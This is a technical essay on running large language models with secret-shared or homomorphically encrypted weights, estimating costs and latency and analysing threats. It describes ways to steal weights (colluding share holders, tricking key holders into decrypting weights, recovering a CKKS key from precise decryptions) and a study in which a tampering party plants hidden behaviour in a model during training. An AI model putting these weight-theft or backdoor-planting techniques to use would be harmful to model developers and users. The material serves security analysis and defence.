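In Gupta and colleagues' timings of Sigma, activation functions, softmax and normalisation took 49% of the running time on the base version of BERT but only 21% on Llama 2 13B. The rest went mostly on matrix products, the truncation after them, and moving data into the GPU. Eliminating the time spent on those functions would therefore have saved only about a fifth of the running time on the larger model.

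The FuseFSS times are also for models with public weights. Ma and colleagues note that their protocols would work with secret-shared matrix products too, but FuseFSS doesn't speed those up.

The reported keys for LLaMA-7B grew from 69 gigabytes for 16 tokens to 134 gigabytes for 64, or by about 1.4 gigabytes per additional token. If generated tokens use keys at the same rate, a 500-token answer would use up about 700 gigabytes of keys.

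Long prompts make this worse because they require more attention scores. Gupta and colleagues lengthened the prompt for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from 64 to 1,024 tokens. The traffic rose 43-fold to 16 gigabytes, and the time rose 25-fold to 21 seconds. People now routinely give language models documents many times longer than 1,024 tokens.

### An estimate for a model with a trillion weights

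The largest model in the table has 13 billion weights, and the largest whose weights were secret from everyone has 7 billion. The leading closed developers don't publish the size of their models, so the example of a very large model here is Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The following figures are rough estimates based on the smaller runs.

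**Storage.** With replicated sharing among three parties, each holder stores two 8-byte numbers per weight, or 16.8 terabytes. The plaintext model takes 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Each holder would need 88 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each to keep its shares loaded, compared with 11 for the whole plaintext model. Shamir sharing would halve the storage because it needs only one number per weight. Any organisation that already runs AI hardware on a large scale could afford either scheme's storage.

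AI chips are fast because they multiply short numbers, often 8 bits long. The shares are 64 bits long and look random, so the parties can't shorten them. A chip can split each share into eight 8-bit pieces and multiply the pieces. It needs only 36 of the 64 products, because the others only affect digits that the protocol drops. Each of the three parties does two of these 64-bit multiplications for every multiplication of secret values, which comes to 72 short multiplications per party and 216 in total, compared with one in plaintext.

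If this were a service's main expense, a million tokens that cost $10 in plaintext would cost about $2,000. The cost in real systems could be higher or lower, depending on how well they use their chips.

The delay from arithmetic would be less of a problem, because a holder can spread the work over its 88 GPUs. A modern GPU can read its entire memory in a few hundredths of a second.

**Traffic.** Suppose the model has 60 layers, represents each token as 7,000 activations, and has three quarters of its active weights in the experts (sub-networks, only some of which run for each token). It would evaluate about five times as many activation functions per token as LLaMA-7B. PUMA sent 0.22 gigabytes per token when running LLaMA-7B, so the larger model would require roughly one gigabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in a tenth of a second.

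All of this assumes that the share holders run only the 49 billion weights the token needs, which they can do only if they know which weights those are.

### Do the share holders need to hide the routing?

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a small matrix scores the experts to select which ones process each token, a step called routing. Running every expert would hide the selection, but it would use 1.05 trillion weights per token instead of 49 billion, or about 21 times the computation. Including the overhead of working on shares, this would take more than 4,000 times as much arithmetic as running the plaintext model.

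Researchers have found ways to avoid this when one party knows the weights. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two parties, a client with a private prompt and a server with the weights in plaintext. The client supplies an encrypted list with a one for the chosen expert and zeros for the others. The server multiplies each expert's weights by the matching number in the list and adds up the results to get an encrypted copy of the chosen expert. It then runs only that expert, without learning which one it is.

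With this method, a model 63 times larger took 15.2 times as long. Shen and colleagues also report 1.8 to 7.1 times less traffic than earlier systems. Their models send each token to one expert, whereas many current models send it to several.

The method doesn't carry over well to secret-shared weights. The server can multiply its own plaintext weights by encrypted numbers without sending anything, but share holders would have to exchange a message for every entry of the selected matrices. With 49 billion active weights, each party could have to send up to 390 gigabytes per token.

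The parties would do better to select results instead of weights. They could multiply the token by every expert's first matrices, since matrix products need little traffic, and then secretly pick out the chosen experts' results before applying the activation function, which needs much more. Under the assumptions above, they would send around 5 gigabytes per token, compared with 20 to 30 if they ran every expert in full. But they would still have to do the arithmetic for all 1.05 trillion weights.

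*CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) processes many tokens together and balances the load between experts, so that the amount of work each expert gets doesn't reveal the routing. On models with up to 16.4 billion weights, this cut delay by a factor of 2.8 to 3.5 and traffic by a factor of 2.9 to 4.3, compared with a baseline that doesn't take advantage of the routing. The method loses some accuracy, though Zhou and colleagues describe the loss as minimal.

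Both papers hide the routing to protect the user's prompt, because the choice of experts reveals information about the token. If the share holders are allowed to read the prompts anyway, the routing needs to be hidden only if it would reveal the weights.

Revealing which experts the model picks leaks some information about the weights, since the choice depends on them. If a model picks 8 out of 256 experts in each of 60 layers, every token reveals up to about 2,900 bits. The weights take up 17 trillion bits at two bytes each, so it would take nearly 6 billion tokens to reveal as many bits as the weights contain. A popular service can process that many tokens quickly.

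The danger is probably smaller than the bit count suggests. A party that sees the routing learns which experts scored higher than others, but it doesn't learn the scores or the activations that produced them, so it can't set up the equations that would reveal a weight matrix from its inputs and outputs. Many of the bits are also redundant, because similar tokens go to similar experts. A more realistic worry is that a share holder could use the routing as an extra signal when training its own imitation of the model.

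Revealing the routing would make the service about 21 times cheaper to run, so a developer would be under a lot of pressure to do it. But the usual proof that the parties learn nothing except the agreed output would no longer apply, and a new security argument would have to replace it. The share holders could reduce the leak by secretly shuffling a large batch of tokens before they open the routing, so that they see how many tokens each expert receives but not which ones. A developer could also avoid the problem by using a dense model, in which every token goes through all the weights, though dense models need more computation for the same ability.

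### How distance adds to the delay

More hardware can shorten the computation, but messages still take time to travel. Since the parties have to finish each communication round before the next, the waiting time per token is at least:

number of layers × rounds per layer × round-trip time

Ma and colleagues project running time on slower networks by adding the computing time, the time needed to send the data, and the number of communication rounds multiplied by the round-trip time. For the base version of BERT on a network with a 4-millisecond round trip, they project 9.94 seconds, including 1.02 seconds for computing and 4.46 seconds for sending the data. The remaining 4.46 seconds implies about 1,116 rounds, or 93 for each of the 12 layers. Their figures for BERT-large also give 93 rounds per layer.

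Gupta and colleagues' test over a slow network is a useful check because they measured those times instead of projecting them. If traffic was equally heavy in both directions, the time left after computing and sending would cover about 57 rounds per layer for BERT and 93 for Llama 2 13B. So 93 is a reasonable figure for a large model with this type of protocol. Three-party protocols such as PUMA's probably need more, because their comparisons take more rounds.

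Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so every 100 kilometres between two sites adds at least a millisecond to the round trip. With 93 rounds per layer, the share holders would wait at least this long for each token:

| Distance between share holders | Round trip | LLaMA-7B (32 layers) | Model with 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data centre | 0.1 ms | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
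| 100 km | 1 ms | 3 s | 6 s |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 30 s | 56 s |
| 10,000 km | 100 ms | 5 min | 9 min |

Waiting for messages would add nearly five minutes to a 500-token answer from the 60-layer model if all the share holders were in one data centre, and more than three days if they were 10,000 kilometres apart. When the parties send their messages at the same time, each round takes only a one-way trip, which could halve these times. Real networks add further delays because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the way has to forward each message.

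Within one data centre, the model would be slow but usable for conversation. With share holders on different continents, it would be too slow for a chatbot, but they could still use it for work that can wait for days, such as analysing a set of documents overnight or over a weekend.

### What faster protocols can and cannot change

Faster computation does little to reduce this delay. FuseFSS cut the running time of the base version of BERT by 29% on a local link, but it reduced the rounds per layer only from about 94 to 93. Ma and colleagues project that the saving would fall to 11% with a 4-millisecond round trip, and it would almost vanish over longer distances.

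Protocols designed to use fewer rounds would help more. But the steps within a layer depend on one another, so a layer would still need about ten rounds even if each step took only one. With the parties 10,000 kilometres apart, a 60-layer model would then take one minute per token instead of nine minutes. Homomorphic encryption avoids the rounds by doing the computation in one place.

The share holders can also generate many more tokens per hour by processing users' prompts together, for example by sending the data for a thousand prompts in the same round of messages. Each user still waits just as long for each token, and the traffic and the number of keys needed grow with the number of users.

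The share holders could shorten the wait by letting a small public model guess the next few tokens, then checking all the guesses in a single pass through the large model. Checking several tokens at once takes little extra time. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a pass over 64 tokens took only 1.6 times as long as a pass over 16. If three guesses in a row were right on average, each pass would yield four tokens, and the wait per token would fall to a quarter.

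Even with all of these methods combined, a pass over a 10,000-kilometre intercontinental link would still take about a minute and produce a handful of tokens. By far the most effective measure is to put the share holders' machines close together, ideally in the same building. But then a single landlord, power failure or police raid could affect all of them at once, and the developer wanted independent share holders so that nobody could get at every share.

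## Could homomorphic encryption let one operator run weights it cannot read?

Multiparty computation slows down when the parties are far apart. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) still treats long-distance links as the realistic case, because it is hard to guarantee that parties won't collude if all their servers are in one place. Homomorphic encryption (HE) largely avoids this problem, because one operator does the whole computation. If the weights were encrypted and someone else had the key, the operator could run a model it couldn't read.

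Researchers can now run a language model with 8 billion weights under homomorphic encryption on a single GPU, but they encrypt the user's prompt and leave the weights in plaintext. Encrypting the weights too would slow the computation and make the stored model much larger.

### How CKKS computes on encrypted numbers

Most of these systems use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. In a toy version, the secret key is s = 3 and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. To encrypt 420, we add a small random error, say 2, pick a random number, say a = 251, and compute b = 422 − 251 × 3, which is 669 modulo 1,000. The ciphertext is the pair (251, 669). Someone who knows the key computes 251 × 3 + 669 = 1,422 and reduces this modulo 1,000 to get 422, which is close to 420.

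The operator doubles the encrypted number by doubling both halves of the pair, which gives (502, 338). This decrypts to 844, close to 840. It adds two encrypted numbers by adding their pairs. In the real scheme, a, b and s are polynomials with thousands of coefficients. The errors make it infeasible to work out the key, even for someone who knows some of the messages.

Packing puts many numbers into one CKKS ciphertext, each in its own slot. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes THEMIS, a system whose ciphertexts each have 32,768 slots. One operation adds or multiplies all the slots at once. A matrix product also has to add up numbers from different slots, so the operator rotates the whole list until the right numbers line up. A rotation takes much longer than an addition, and much of the recent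 progress comes from arranging the numbers so that the computation needs fewer rotations.

**The operator can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row.** CKKS stores decimals as scaled whole numbers, so the operator has to remove surplus digits after each multiplication, as in MPC. The modulus is a product of many primes, and *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that each removal uses one up. When only one prime is left, the operator can't multiply any more. THEMIS starts with enough primes for 37 multiplications in a row, far too few for a model with 32 layers.

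When a ciphertext can take no more multiplications, the operator can refresh it by bootstrapping, which runs a form of decryption under encryption using an encrypted copy of the key. The result encrypts nearly the same numbers and allows more multiplications. In THEMIS, bootstrapping takes about a fifth of a typical layer's running time.

CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so functions such as softmax and SiLU must be approximated by polynomials. PUMA used secret comparisons to choose between several polynomials, but comparisons are very slow under CKKS. Fan and colleagues instead ran the model on sample text, recorded the range of inputs to each function in each layer, widened that range by a safety factor of 1.2, and fitted a single polynomial to it. An input outside the range could produce a badly wrong result without the operator seeing it.

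For softmax, they first halve the scores several times so that a simple polynomial works well. They then undo each halving by squaring the resulting proportions and rescaling them to add up to one. Squaring 0.6 and 0.4, for example, gives 0.36 and 0.16, which become 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. Softmax gives the same result when the scores are twice as far apart.

These polynomial substitutes do little damage to the model. When Fan and colleagues used them without encryption, the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. They haven't yet reported the encrypted model's perplexity, and their table has "XXX" in its place. In three encrypted runs on one test prompt, the model produced the expected next token.

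### What it costs to run a model on an encrypted prompt

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that divides an encrypted computation among several GPUs. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) focuses on generating text token by token. Both groups used Llama-3-8B, as did Fan and colleagues.

| Source | What the system processes | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (THEMIS) | 128 encrypted tokens | 1 H100 | 366.4 s |
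| You and colleagues (TurboFHE) | 128 encrypted tokens and 2 public ones | 1 H100 | 94.5 s |
| Same | Same | 8 H100s | 25.3 s |
| Same | Same | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Yu and colleagues (Cachemir) | One new token | GPU | Under 100 s |

The THEMIS and TurboFHE times cover only the prompt. To generate an answer, the operator also has to process each new token in turn. Yu and colleagues avoid reprocessing the earlier text by storing its attention keys and values in encrypted form. At 100 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would still take about 14 hours.

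TurboFHE on one GPU takes about four times as long to process a prompt as Sigma, the two-party system with a dealer. But Sigma used up 255 gigabytes of fresh keys per prompt for a slightly smaller model, while an HE operator can reuse the same helper keys for every prompt.

Eight H100s are only 3.7 times as fast as one because many steps, including the chains of bootstraps in softmax and normalisation, have to wait for earlier ones. Memory is another limit. Huang and colleagues could not fit one layer of even BERT-base into their GPU's memory, and they found that HE scales worse to longer prompts than ordinary MPC does.

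More of the code for this work is becoming public. Fan and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source system to run Llama-3 end to end with GPU-accelerated CKKS, though *HE-Guardrail* (2026) credits an earlier system, MOAI, with an open-source demonstration on Llama-3-8B prompts.

### The operator can still read the weights

In all three systems, the client has the key and the operator has the weights in plaintext. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the server's weights, and their security analysis treats the weights as public. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights from the client, but the server owns the model and can read it. Huang and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement for HE.

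A developer that adopted one of these systems couldn't read its users' prompts. But it would still have the plaintext weights, both in storage and while the model runs, so it would be no closer to passing the four-part test.

To protect the weights, the operator would have to hold them only as ciphertexts, and someone else would have to hold the key. *FAME* (Xu, Kannan and Prasanna, 2025) describes such an arrangement, in which a model's owner uploads the encrypted model to a cloud company and the company runs it on encrypted inputs. The paper notes that most work on speeding up homomorphic encryption instead assumes the model is unencrypted.

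As with MPC, leaving the prompts readable would save little, because the activations would be ciphertexts from the first matrix product onwards.

### What changes when the weights are ciphertexts

In the toy scheme, multiplying the ciphertext (a, b) by a readable weight w takes two multiplications, w × a and w × b. If the weight is also a ciphertext, (c, d), the operator has to multiply out

(as + b)(cs + d) = ac·s² + (ad + bc)·s + bd

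without knowing s. That takes four multiplications. It also leaves a term in s², which the operator has to remove with a helper key to get back to a pair.

The same ratio holds for whole matrices. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) turns the product of a plaintext matrix and an encrypted one into two ordinary matrix products, and the product of two encrypted matrices into four. For large square matrices, encrypted multiplication took 4 to 12 times as long as ordinary double-precision (64-bit) multiplication. That overhead is very small for HE, but AI chips run language models with much shorter numbers, which they can multiply far faster.

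By this count, encrypting the weights would only double the work in the matrix products. But Cheon, Kang and Lee (2025) point out that these fast methods work only when the matrices are about as large as the scheme's polynomials. THEMIS uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, while the dimensions of Llama-3-8B's matrices range from 1,024 to 14,336. An operator could use smaller polynomials for the matrix products, but it would then have to keep converting between the two sizes. Generating text makes the mismatch worse, because each new token is a matrix with a single column. The operator could add columns by processing many users' prompts together.

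Readable weights also allow shortcuts. *ENSI* (2025) uses a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so the server can add, subtract or skip encrypted numbers instead of multiplying them. The server needs to know each weight to choose the right operation.

An operator can store plaintext weights in compact form and convert them as needed, but encrypted weights stay large. With THEMIS's settings, a fresh ciphertext takes about 40 megabytes, or 1,200 bytes per slot, compared with 2 bytes for an ordinary weight. Llama-3-8B would grow from 16 gigabytes to nearly 10 terabytes.

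The operator can use much less storage by keeping only enough primes for a single multiplication, which takes about 64 bytes per weight. Llama-3-8B would then need half a terabyte. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 would need 67 terabytes, about four times what each of three share holders would store under replicated sharing. The operator would have to do each matrix product just before a bootstrap, when the activations also have few primes left. Bae and colleagues recommend this order anyway for large products.

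**Running time.** No one seems to have published a run of a large language model with encrypted weights. Trask's encrypted networks were tiny, and later work on language models has mostly encrypted prompts rather than weights. The closest timing evidence comes from encrypted matrix products.

THEMIS already multiplies encrypted numbers by each other when it computes attention, since the queries, keys and values all depend on the prompt. In one layer, it does about 134 million of these multiplications in 0.8 seconds, and about 28 billion multiplications by plaintext weights in 5.3 seconds. Multiplying two encrypted numbers therefore takes about 31 times as long as multiplying an encrypted number by a plaintext weight. If encrypting the weights slowed the weight multiplications by the same factor, a 128-token prompt would take about an hour and a half instead of six minutes.

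This is probably too pessimistic, because the matrices in attention are small and awkwardly shaped. Park (2025), in *Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied two encrypted 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 85.2 seconds on a single CPU thread. The layers of Llama-3-8B contain as many weights as 416 such matrices. At Park's speed, the weight products for 4,096 tokens would take about ten hours on one thread, or nine seconds per token. Bootstrapping, attention and the polynomial functions would add time, but a large server could split the work across more than a hundred threads. So encrypting the weights might slow the matrix products by a factor of 2 to 30, depending on how well the fast methods suit a real model.

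The overhead would be greater for a mixture-of-experts model, because the operator would have to run every expert or ask the key holders to decrypt the routing in every layer.

### Who holds the key?

A single key holder could decrypt the weights once it had the ciphertexts. If that key holder were the developer, encryption would protect the weights from the cloud company that runs the model, but the developer would have the same access to them as before.

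Threshold FHE lets several organisations share the key so that they can decrypt only by working together. In the toy scheme, three holders could split the key, 3, into 613, 155 and 235, which add up to 1,003, or 3 modulo 1,000. To decrypt (251, 669), each holder multiplies 251 by its own piece and publishes the last three digits of the result, giving 863, 905 and 985. Adding all three to 669 gives 3,422, which is 422 modulo 1,000, the same answer as before.

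This isn't safe yet, because anyone who knows the 251 can work back from 863 to 613. Each holder therefore has to add a random error to its result before publishing it. The holders can also choose their own pieces at random when they set up the scheme, so nobody ever has the whole key. Somebody still has to encrypt the weights, and would see them in plaintext unless the model was also trained under encryption.

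The key holders exchange far less data than the parties in MPC. They exchange only one round of messages per token, after the operator has run the model. Share holders 10,000 kilometres apart would wait nine minutes for each token from the 60-layer model in the last section, while key holders at that distance would wait about a tenth of a second plus the operator's computing time. The scores for Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens fit into four ciphertexts, so each key holder would send about 2 megabytes per token, compared with 220 megabytes of traffic in PUMA for a model of similar size.

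Threshold FHE still depends on the key holders not colluding, at least if they can get the ciphertexts. A key share could be as small as 16 kilobytes, so an insider could copy it far more easily than several terabytes of weight shares.

The operator might also trick honest key holders into decrypting the weights, because they can't tell encrypted weights from an encrypted answer. If it sent them four ciphertexts of weights in place of each token's scores, it would get back about 131,000 weights each time and would have all of Llama-3-8B after about 61,000 tokens, which a busy service produces quickly.

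Share holders in MPC know which result they are opening because they take part in every step that leads to it. Key holders would need another way to check what they are decrypting. They could repeat the operator's computation or require a cryptographic proof that the operator had done what they agreed, but either would take a great deal of extra computation at this scale.

As a less demanding precaution, the key holders could convert the encrypted scores into secret shares, use MPC to find the highest score, and release only the corresponding token. A dishonest operator would then learn at most 17 bits per token, so it would need more than 7 billion tokens to extract the whole model.

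Zhu and colleagues use a similar conversion between CKKS and secret shares, masking the encrypted numbers before decrypting them. They convert at every softmax, activation function and normalisation, and use HE only for the matrix products. With BERT-base, this made their system 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as systems that use HE alone. With distant key holders, though, the conversions would bring back many of the communication rounds that HE avoids.

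### How a decrypted answer can reveal the key

In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that CKKS has a weakness when people without the key see decrypted results. A CKKS decryption still contains the small error from the ciphertext, and the secrecy of the key depends on that error staying unknown.

In the toy scheme, suppose the operator has the ciphertext (251, 669) and learns that it decrypts to exactly 422. Then 251 × s must equal 422 − 669, which is 753 modulo 1,000, so s must be 3. If the operator had learned only the rounded answer, 420, the same calculation would have given s = 501, which is wrong. The attack on the real scheme is similar but uses polynomials instead of single numbers.

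This matters less when HE protects prompts, because the client already has the key and can keep its results to itself. A service with encrypted weights would have to give decrypted answers to users who must never learn the key, and the operator could pose as one of those users. Anyone who recovered the key could decrypt the whole model.

The key holders can prevent this by adding a much larger random error before they release a result. This makes the answer less precise, so they may need larger ciphertexts to compensate. Releasing only the chosen token also helps, because the token reveals almost nothing about the error.

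### Faster hardware

GPUs can run CKKS, but they weren't designed for its arithmetic. Xu and colleagues programmed an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, to multiply pairs of encrypted matrices. It was on average 221 times as fast as software on a CPU. Most of the speedup came from keeping ciphertexts on the chip, because practical ciphertexts can be as large as 27 megabytes each and are slow to move in and out of memory.

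The FPGA was compared with slow CPU software, which can reportedly take several tens of seconds to multiply two encrypted 64 × 64 matrices. The weight products for a 128-token prompt to Llama-3-8B amount to 3.4 million multiplications of that size, so they would take about four days even if the FPGA did each one in a tenth of a second. When the matrices are large, Park's method does as much work as one 64 × 64 multiplication in about 0.3 milliseconds on one CPU thread. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of method seems to matter at least as much as the chip.

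Other groups have designed chips specifically for HE and expect large gains from them. In 2026, Huang and colleagues knew of none that a company could buy. They expect hardware trends to favour HE over MPC, because computing usually improves faster than communication.

Homomorphic encryption would have to become much faster to run a frontier model. Mistral Large 4 has about 130 times as many weights as Llama-3-8B, and the operator would have to use all of them. If TurboFHE's running time grew in proportion, and encrypting the weights only doubled it, a 128-token prompt would take seven hours at the speed of one H100. A chip a hundred times as fast would take about four minutes.

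## What happens if the share holders collude or cheat?

Multiparty computation protects the weights only against groups of at most t share holders, where t is the collusion threshold. Any t holders can pool their shares, their random numbers and every message they received and still learn nothing about the weights beyond what the agreed outputs reveal. In most schemes, one more holder is enough to rebuild every weight exactly, without breaking any encryption. In the earlier example of Shamir sharing, where a line hid the weight 7, two holders can combine their points, draw the line and read off the 7.

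Holders can also cheat by departing from the protocol, for instance by sending false numbers to the others. Cryptographers have good defences against this, though these add overhead. They have much weaker defences against holders who follow the protocol but swap shares in private.

### How many holders have to collude

| Arrangement | Organisations | Largest group that learns nothing | Smallest group that can rebuild the weights | Chance that enough are willing |
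|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, no dealer | 2 | 1 | Both | 1% |
| Two parties and a dealer | 3 | 1 | Any 2 | 2.8% |
| Three parties, replicated sharing | 3 | 1 | Any 2 | 2.8% |
| Five parties, Shamir sharing, honest majority | 5 | 2 | Any 3 | 0.9% |
| Five parties, dishonest majority | 5 | 4 | All 5 | 0.001% |

The last column is based on an assumed 10% chance that each organisation would be willing to collude, independently of the others. Real organisations are less independent, since they may share investors or answer to a government that can force them all to cooperate. But the column still shows that three parties can be worse than two, because a thief needs a willing pair in either case and three organisations contain three pairs instead of one.

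In the honest-majority schemes, stealing the model also takes fewer holders than running it. Replicated sharing needs all three parties for every multiplication, but any two of them can rebuild the weights and run the model in plaintext. With Shamir sharing among five holders at a threshold of two, multiplication needs all five, but any three can rebuild the weights. A holder who refuses to take part can therefore stop the official service without preventing the others from stealing the model.

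### What a higher threshold costs

Honest-majority protocols are fast because the holders' shares overlap or contain some redundancy, which lets the holders multiply secret-shared values with little preparation. If all but one of the holders may collude, the shares can't have this redundancy. The holders then need Beaver triples or similar material, which they must get from a dealer or make themselves with slower cryptography.

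*Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, gives running times for both approaches on BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights. BumbleBee, which has two parties and no dealer, took 185 seconds to process 128 tokens. PUMA, which has three parties, took 44 seconds. The comparison is rough because Cheng and colleagues ran BumbleBee on their own machines but copied PUMA's time from its paper. It suggests that a model would take about four times as long to run if recovering the weights required both of two parties to collude, rather than any two of three.

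Protocols that tolerate cheating by all but one of many holders are harder to scale. In MOTION, one such framework, every pair of parties has to compute something together. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this pairwise computation as the limit on MOTION's efficiency. The number of pairs grows from 10 with five parties to 190 with twenty. Most machine learning systems that tolerate a dishonest majority have only two parties.

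### A dealer is another party that must not collude

Cheng and colleagues list four systems for running language models, including Sigma, that rely on a trusted third party, called the dealer, to prepare random material. Their papers usually describe them as two-party systems, but the dealer is a third organisation that could recover the weights by colluding with either party.

The dealer and either party could together unmask the weights, even years later, if the dealer kept its masks and the party kept a recording of the masked weights. This risk is easy to overlook because the dealer never handles the weights and can go offline before the first prompt arrives.

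The parties can instead prepare the material themselves, as Jandali and colleagues describe for the two-party system Chameleon, but they then have to do the heavy cryptography. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, by Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, uses secure chips to start its protocol, so the two cloud companies that run it have to trust the chips instead of a third organisation.

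In Mosformer, each of the three holders acts as a dealer for the other two, which removes the need for an extra party. A holder that sent bad keys could make the results wrong, so the recipients test the keys before using them. For example, one kind of key should expand into a hidden list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The recipients add up their shares of the list and reveal only the total, which must be 1. Two of the three holders can still rebuild the weights if they collude.

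### What a holder can do by breaking the rules

Nearly all the systems described so far are semi-honest, meaning their security proofs assume every party follows the protocol. *SecureRouter* (2026) calls this assumption "standard" for running neural networks under encryption. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models about the size of BERT, and PUMA's run of a 7-billion-weight model had only semi-honest security.

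Malicious security also covers parties that send false messages. In most semi-honest protocols, a dishonest party can add a number of its choice to the result of a multiplication. Suppose two parties hold the product 35 as shares of 59 and 76 modulo 100. If the first party changes its share from 59 to 69, the product becomes 45. The other party can't detect the change, because a share of 69 looks as random as a share of 59.

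*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) simulates a party that tampers with training under a semi-honest protocol. Without seeing the data or the weights, the party could plant hidden behaviour in the model, make it less accurate for one contributor's population, or make it leak whether particular records were in the training data. The simulation tested an argument researchers sometimes make, that semi-honest protocols are good enough for established companies because being caught cheating would damage their reputation.

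The planted behaviour worked almost every time and lowered the model's accuracy by at most about 4%. The other parties probably wouldn't notice the drop by testing the finished model, since they wouldn't know how accurate it should have been. Testing would reveal one attack, which recovered training images almost perfectly but left the model no better than random guessing.

These models were small, the largest being two-layer networks, and Jagielski and colleagues simulated the tampering in ordinary arithmetic instead of running a full protocol. Their attacks targeted the training data and the model's behaviour, not the weights. But they cite earlier work by Lehmkuhl and colleagues in which a dishonest client used the same kind of tampering to steal a server's weights while the model was running. A share holder could try something similar by opening a user account, since it could then both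 influence the computation and see the answers.

### How the holders can catch a cheat

The usual defence is to attach a secret tag to every value. The holders generate a random key that none of them knows, and for each secret they also hold shares of its tag, which is the secret multiplied by the key. If the key is 30 and all arithmetic is modulo 101, the tag for 35 is 40. A holder who changes the 35 to 45 must also change the tag to 37, but can't work out that change without the key. A guess here would be right about once in a hundred attempts. Real keys are long enough to make a correct guess very unlikely.

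The holders have to compute the tags alongside the values, so they do much of the work twice. Cheng and colleagues measured the cost by running Mosformer with and without its checks, with all three parties on a fast local network:

| Model and prompt | Parties may cheat? | Running time | Preparation | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | No | 10.9 s | 63.8 s | 41.6 GB |
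| Same | Yes | 25.6 s | 109.5 s | 72.0 GB |
| GPT-2 base, 64 tokens | No | 5.7 s | 33.0 s | 20.6 GB |
| Same | Yes | 17.4 s | 54.8 s | 36.7 GB |

The checks made the run two to three times as long, but the whole job, including preparation, took less than twice as long. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that Mosformer runs faster with the checks than PUMA does without them, but this comparison leaves out preparation. With preparation included, Mosformer takes 135 seconds for BERT-base, about three times as long as PUMA, and sends nearly seven times as much data.

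If protection against cheating also roughly doubled the overhead of running a frontier model, that factor of two would be small next to the existing overhead, which is already a factor of hundreds. But both models in the table have little more than 100 million weights, and Cheng and colleagues consider it currently impractical to run modern large language models under cryptographic protection.

SHARK, a two-party system published in 2025, protects against cheating with function secret sharing, the method Sigma uses. In *LightShark*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that their version is 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as SHARK and sends two-thirds less data for BERT-base. Both systems have malicious security, so the comparison doesn't show how much time or data that security adds.

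Holders could save money by checking only the most vulnerable steps. Jagielski and colleagues suggest protecting the calculation of the model's error during training, which in one earlier system took less than 1% of the computing time. This would stop some of their attacks but not those that tamper with later steps.

When a check fails in Mosformer, the holders stop the computation, so a dishonest holder can interrupt the service but can't corrupt an answer or extract secrets by tampering. The tags don't raise the collusion threshold, because holders can pool their shares without sending any false messages.

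### Would more holders help?

A developer could recruit more holders to make collusion harder. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 11 to 63 parties, far more than the two to four in most systems. They used packed secret sharing, which hides several numbers in one polynomial so that the parties can work on all of them at once. These are their results for VGG16, an image classifier, including preparation:

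| Holders | Largest group that learns nothing | Group that can rebuild everything | Traffic per holder | Time, 0.2 ms round trip | Time, 40 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 6 | 2.3 GB | 55 s | 13 min |
| 21 | 7 | 11 | 1.3 GB | 48 s | 17 min |
| 31 | 12 | 16 | 1.3 GB | 73 s | 25 min |
| 63 | 20 | 32 | 0.7 GB | 139 s | 38 min |

The job took only two and a half to three times as long with 63 holders as with 11, and total traffic rose from 25 to 44 gigabytes. The true increase in time may be even smaller, because Zhang and colleagues ran all 63 parties on 11 servers, where they had to share processors. An earlier system without packing ran out of memory on VGG16 with 63 parties.

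Packing also reduces storage. With 12 weights in each polynomial, a holder would need about 0.7 terabytes for a model the size of Mistral Large 4, compared with 8.4 terabytes under ordinary Shamir sharing.

So extra holders add fairly little overhead once a developer can run the protocol at all. But the tests covered only image classifiers on very small pictures. The original VGG16 has about 138 million weights, roughly a fiftieth as many as LLaMA-7B, and it has no softmax or normalisation of the kind that slows down language models. The protocol also assumes semi-honest holders, and Zhang and colleagues leave malicious security for future work.

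Packing weakens the threshold too. With 63 holders, any 20 learn nothing and any 32 can rebuild everything, but a group between those sizes learns something. Each holder after the twentieth contributes one equation linking the 12 weights in a polynomial. Each equation uses 61-bit numbers, while a weight typically has about 16 bits, so four equations contain more information than all 12 weights. In principle, 24 holders could therefore work out the weights. A developer that uses packing should base its security on how many holders learn nothing, not on the larger number that the formula gives for rebuilding the weights.

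The developer would also have to find 63 independent organisations that can each run part of a large model. If 25 of them rent their servers from the same cloud company, an intruder at that company could get enough shares without persuading anyone to collude.

### Why nobody would notice collusion

Holders can collude without doing anything unusual in the protocol, because each already has its shares legitimately, on machines it controls. Under replicated sharing, a holder lacks only one of the three pieces of each weight, so a second holder only has to give it a copy of that piece. For Mistral Large 4, the copy would take up 8.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. The honest holder would keep receiving correct messages and see nothing wrong.

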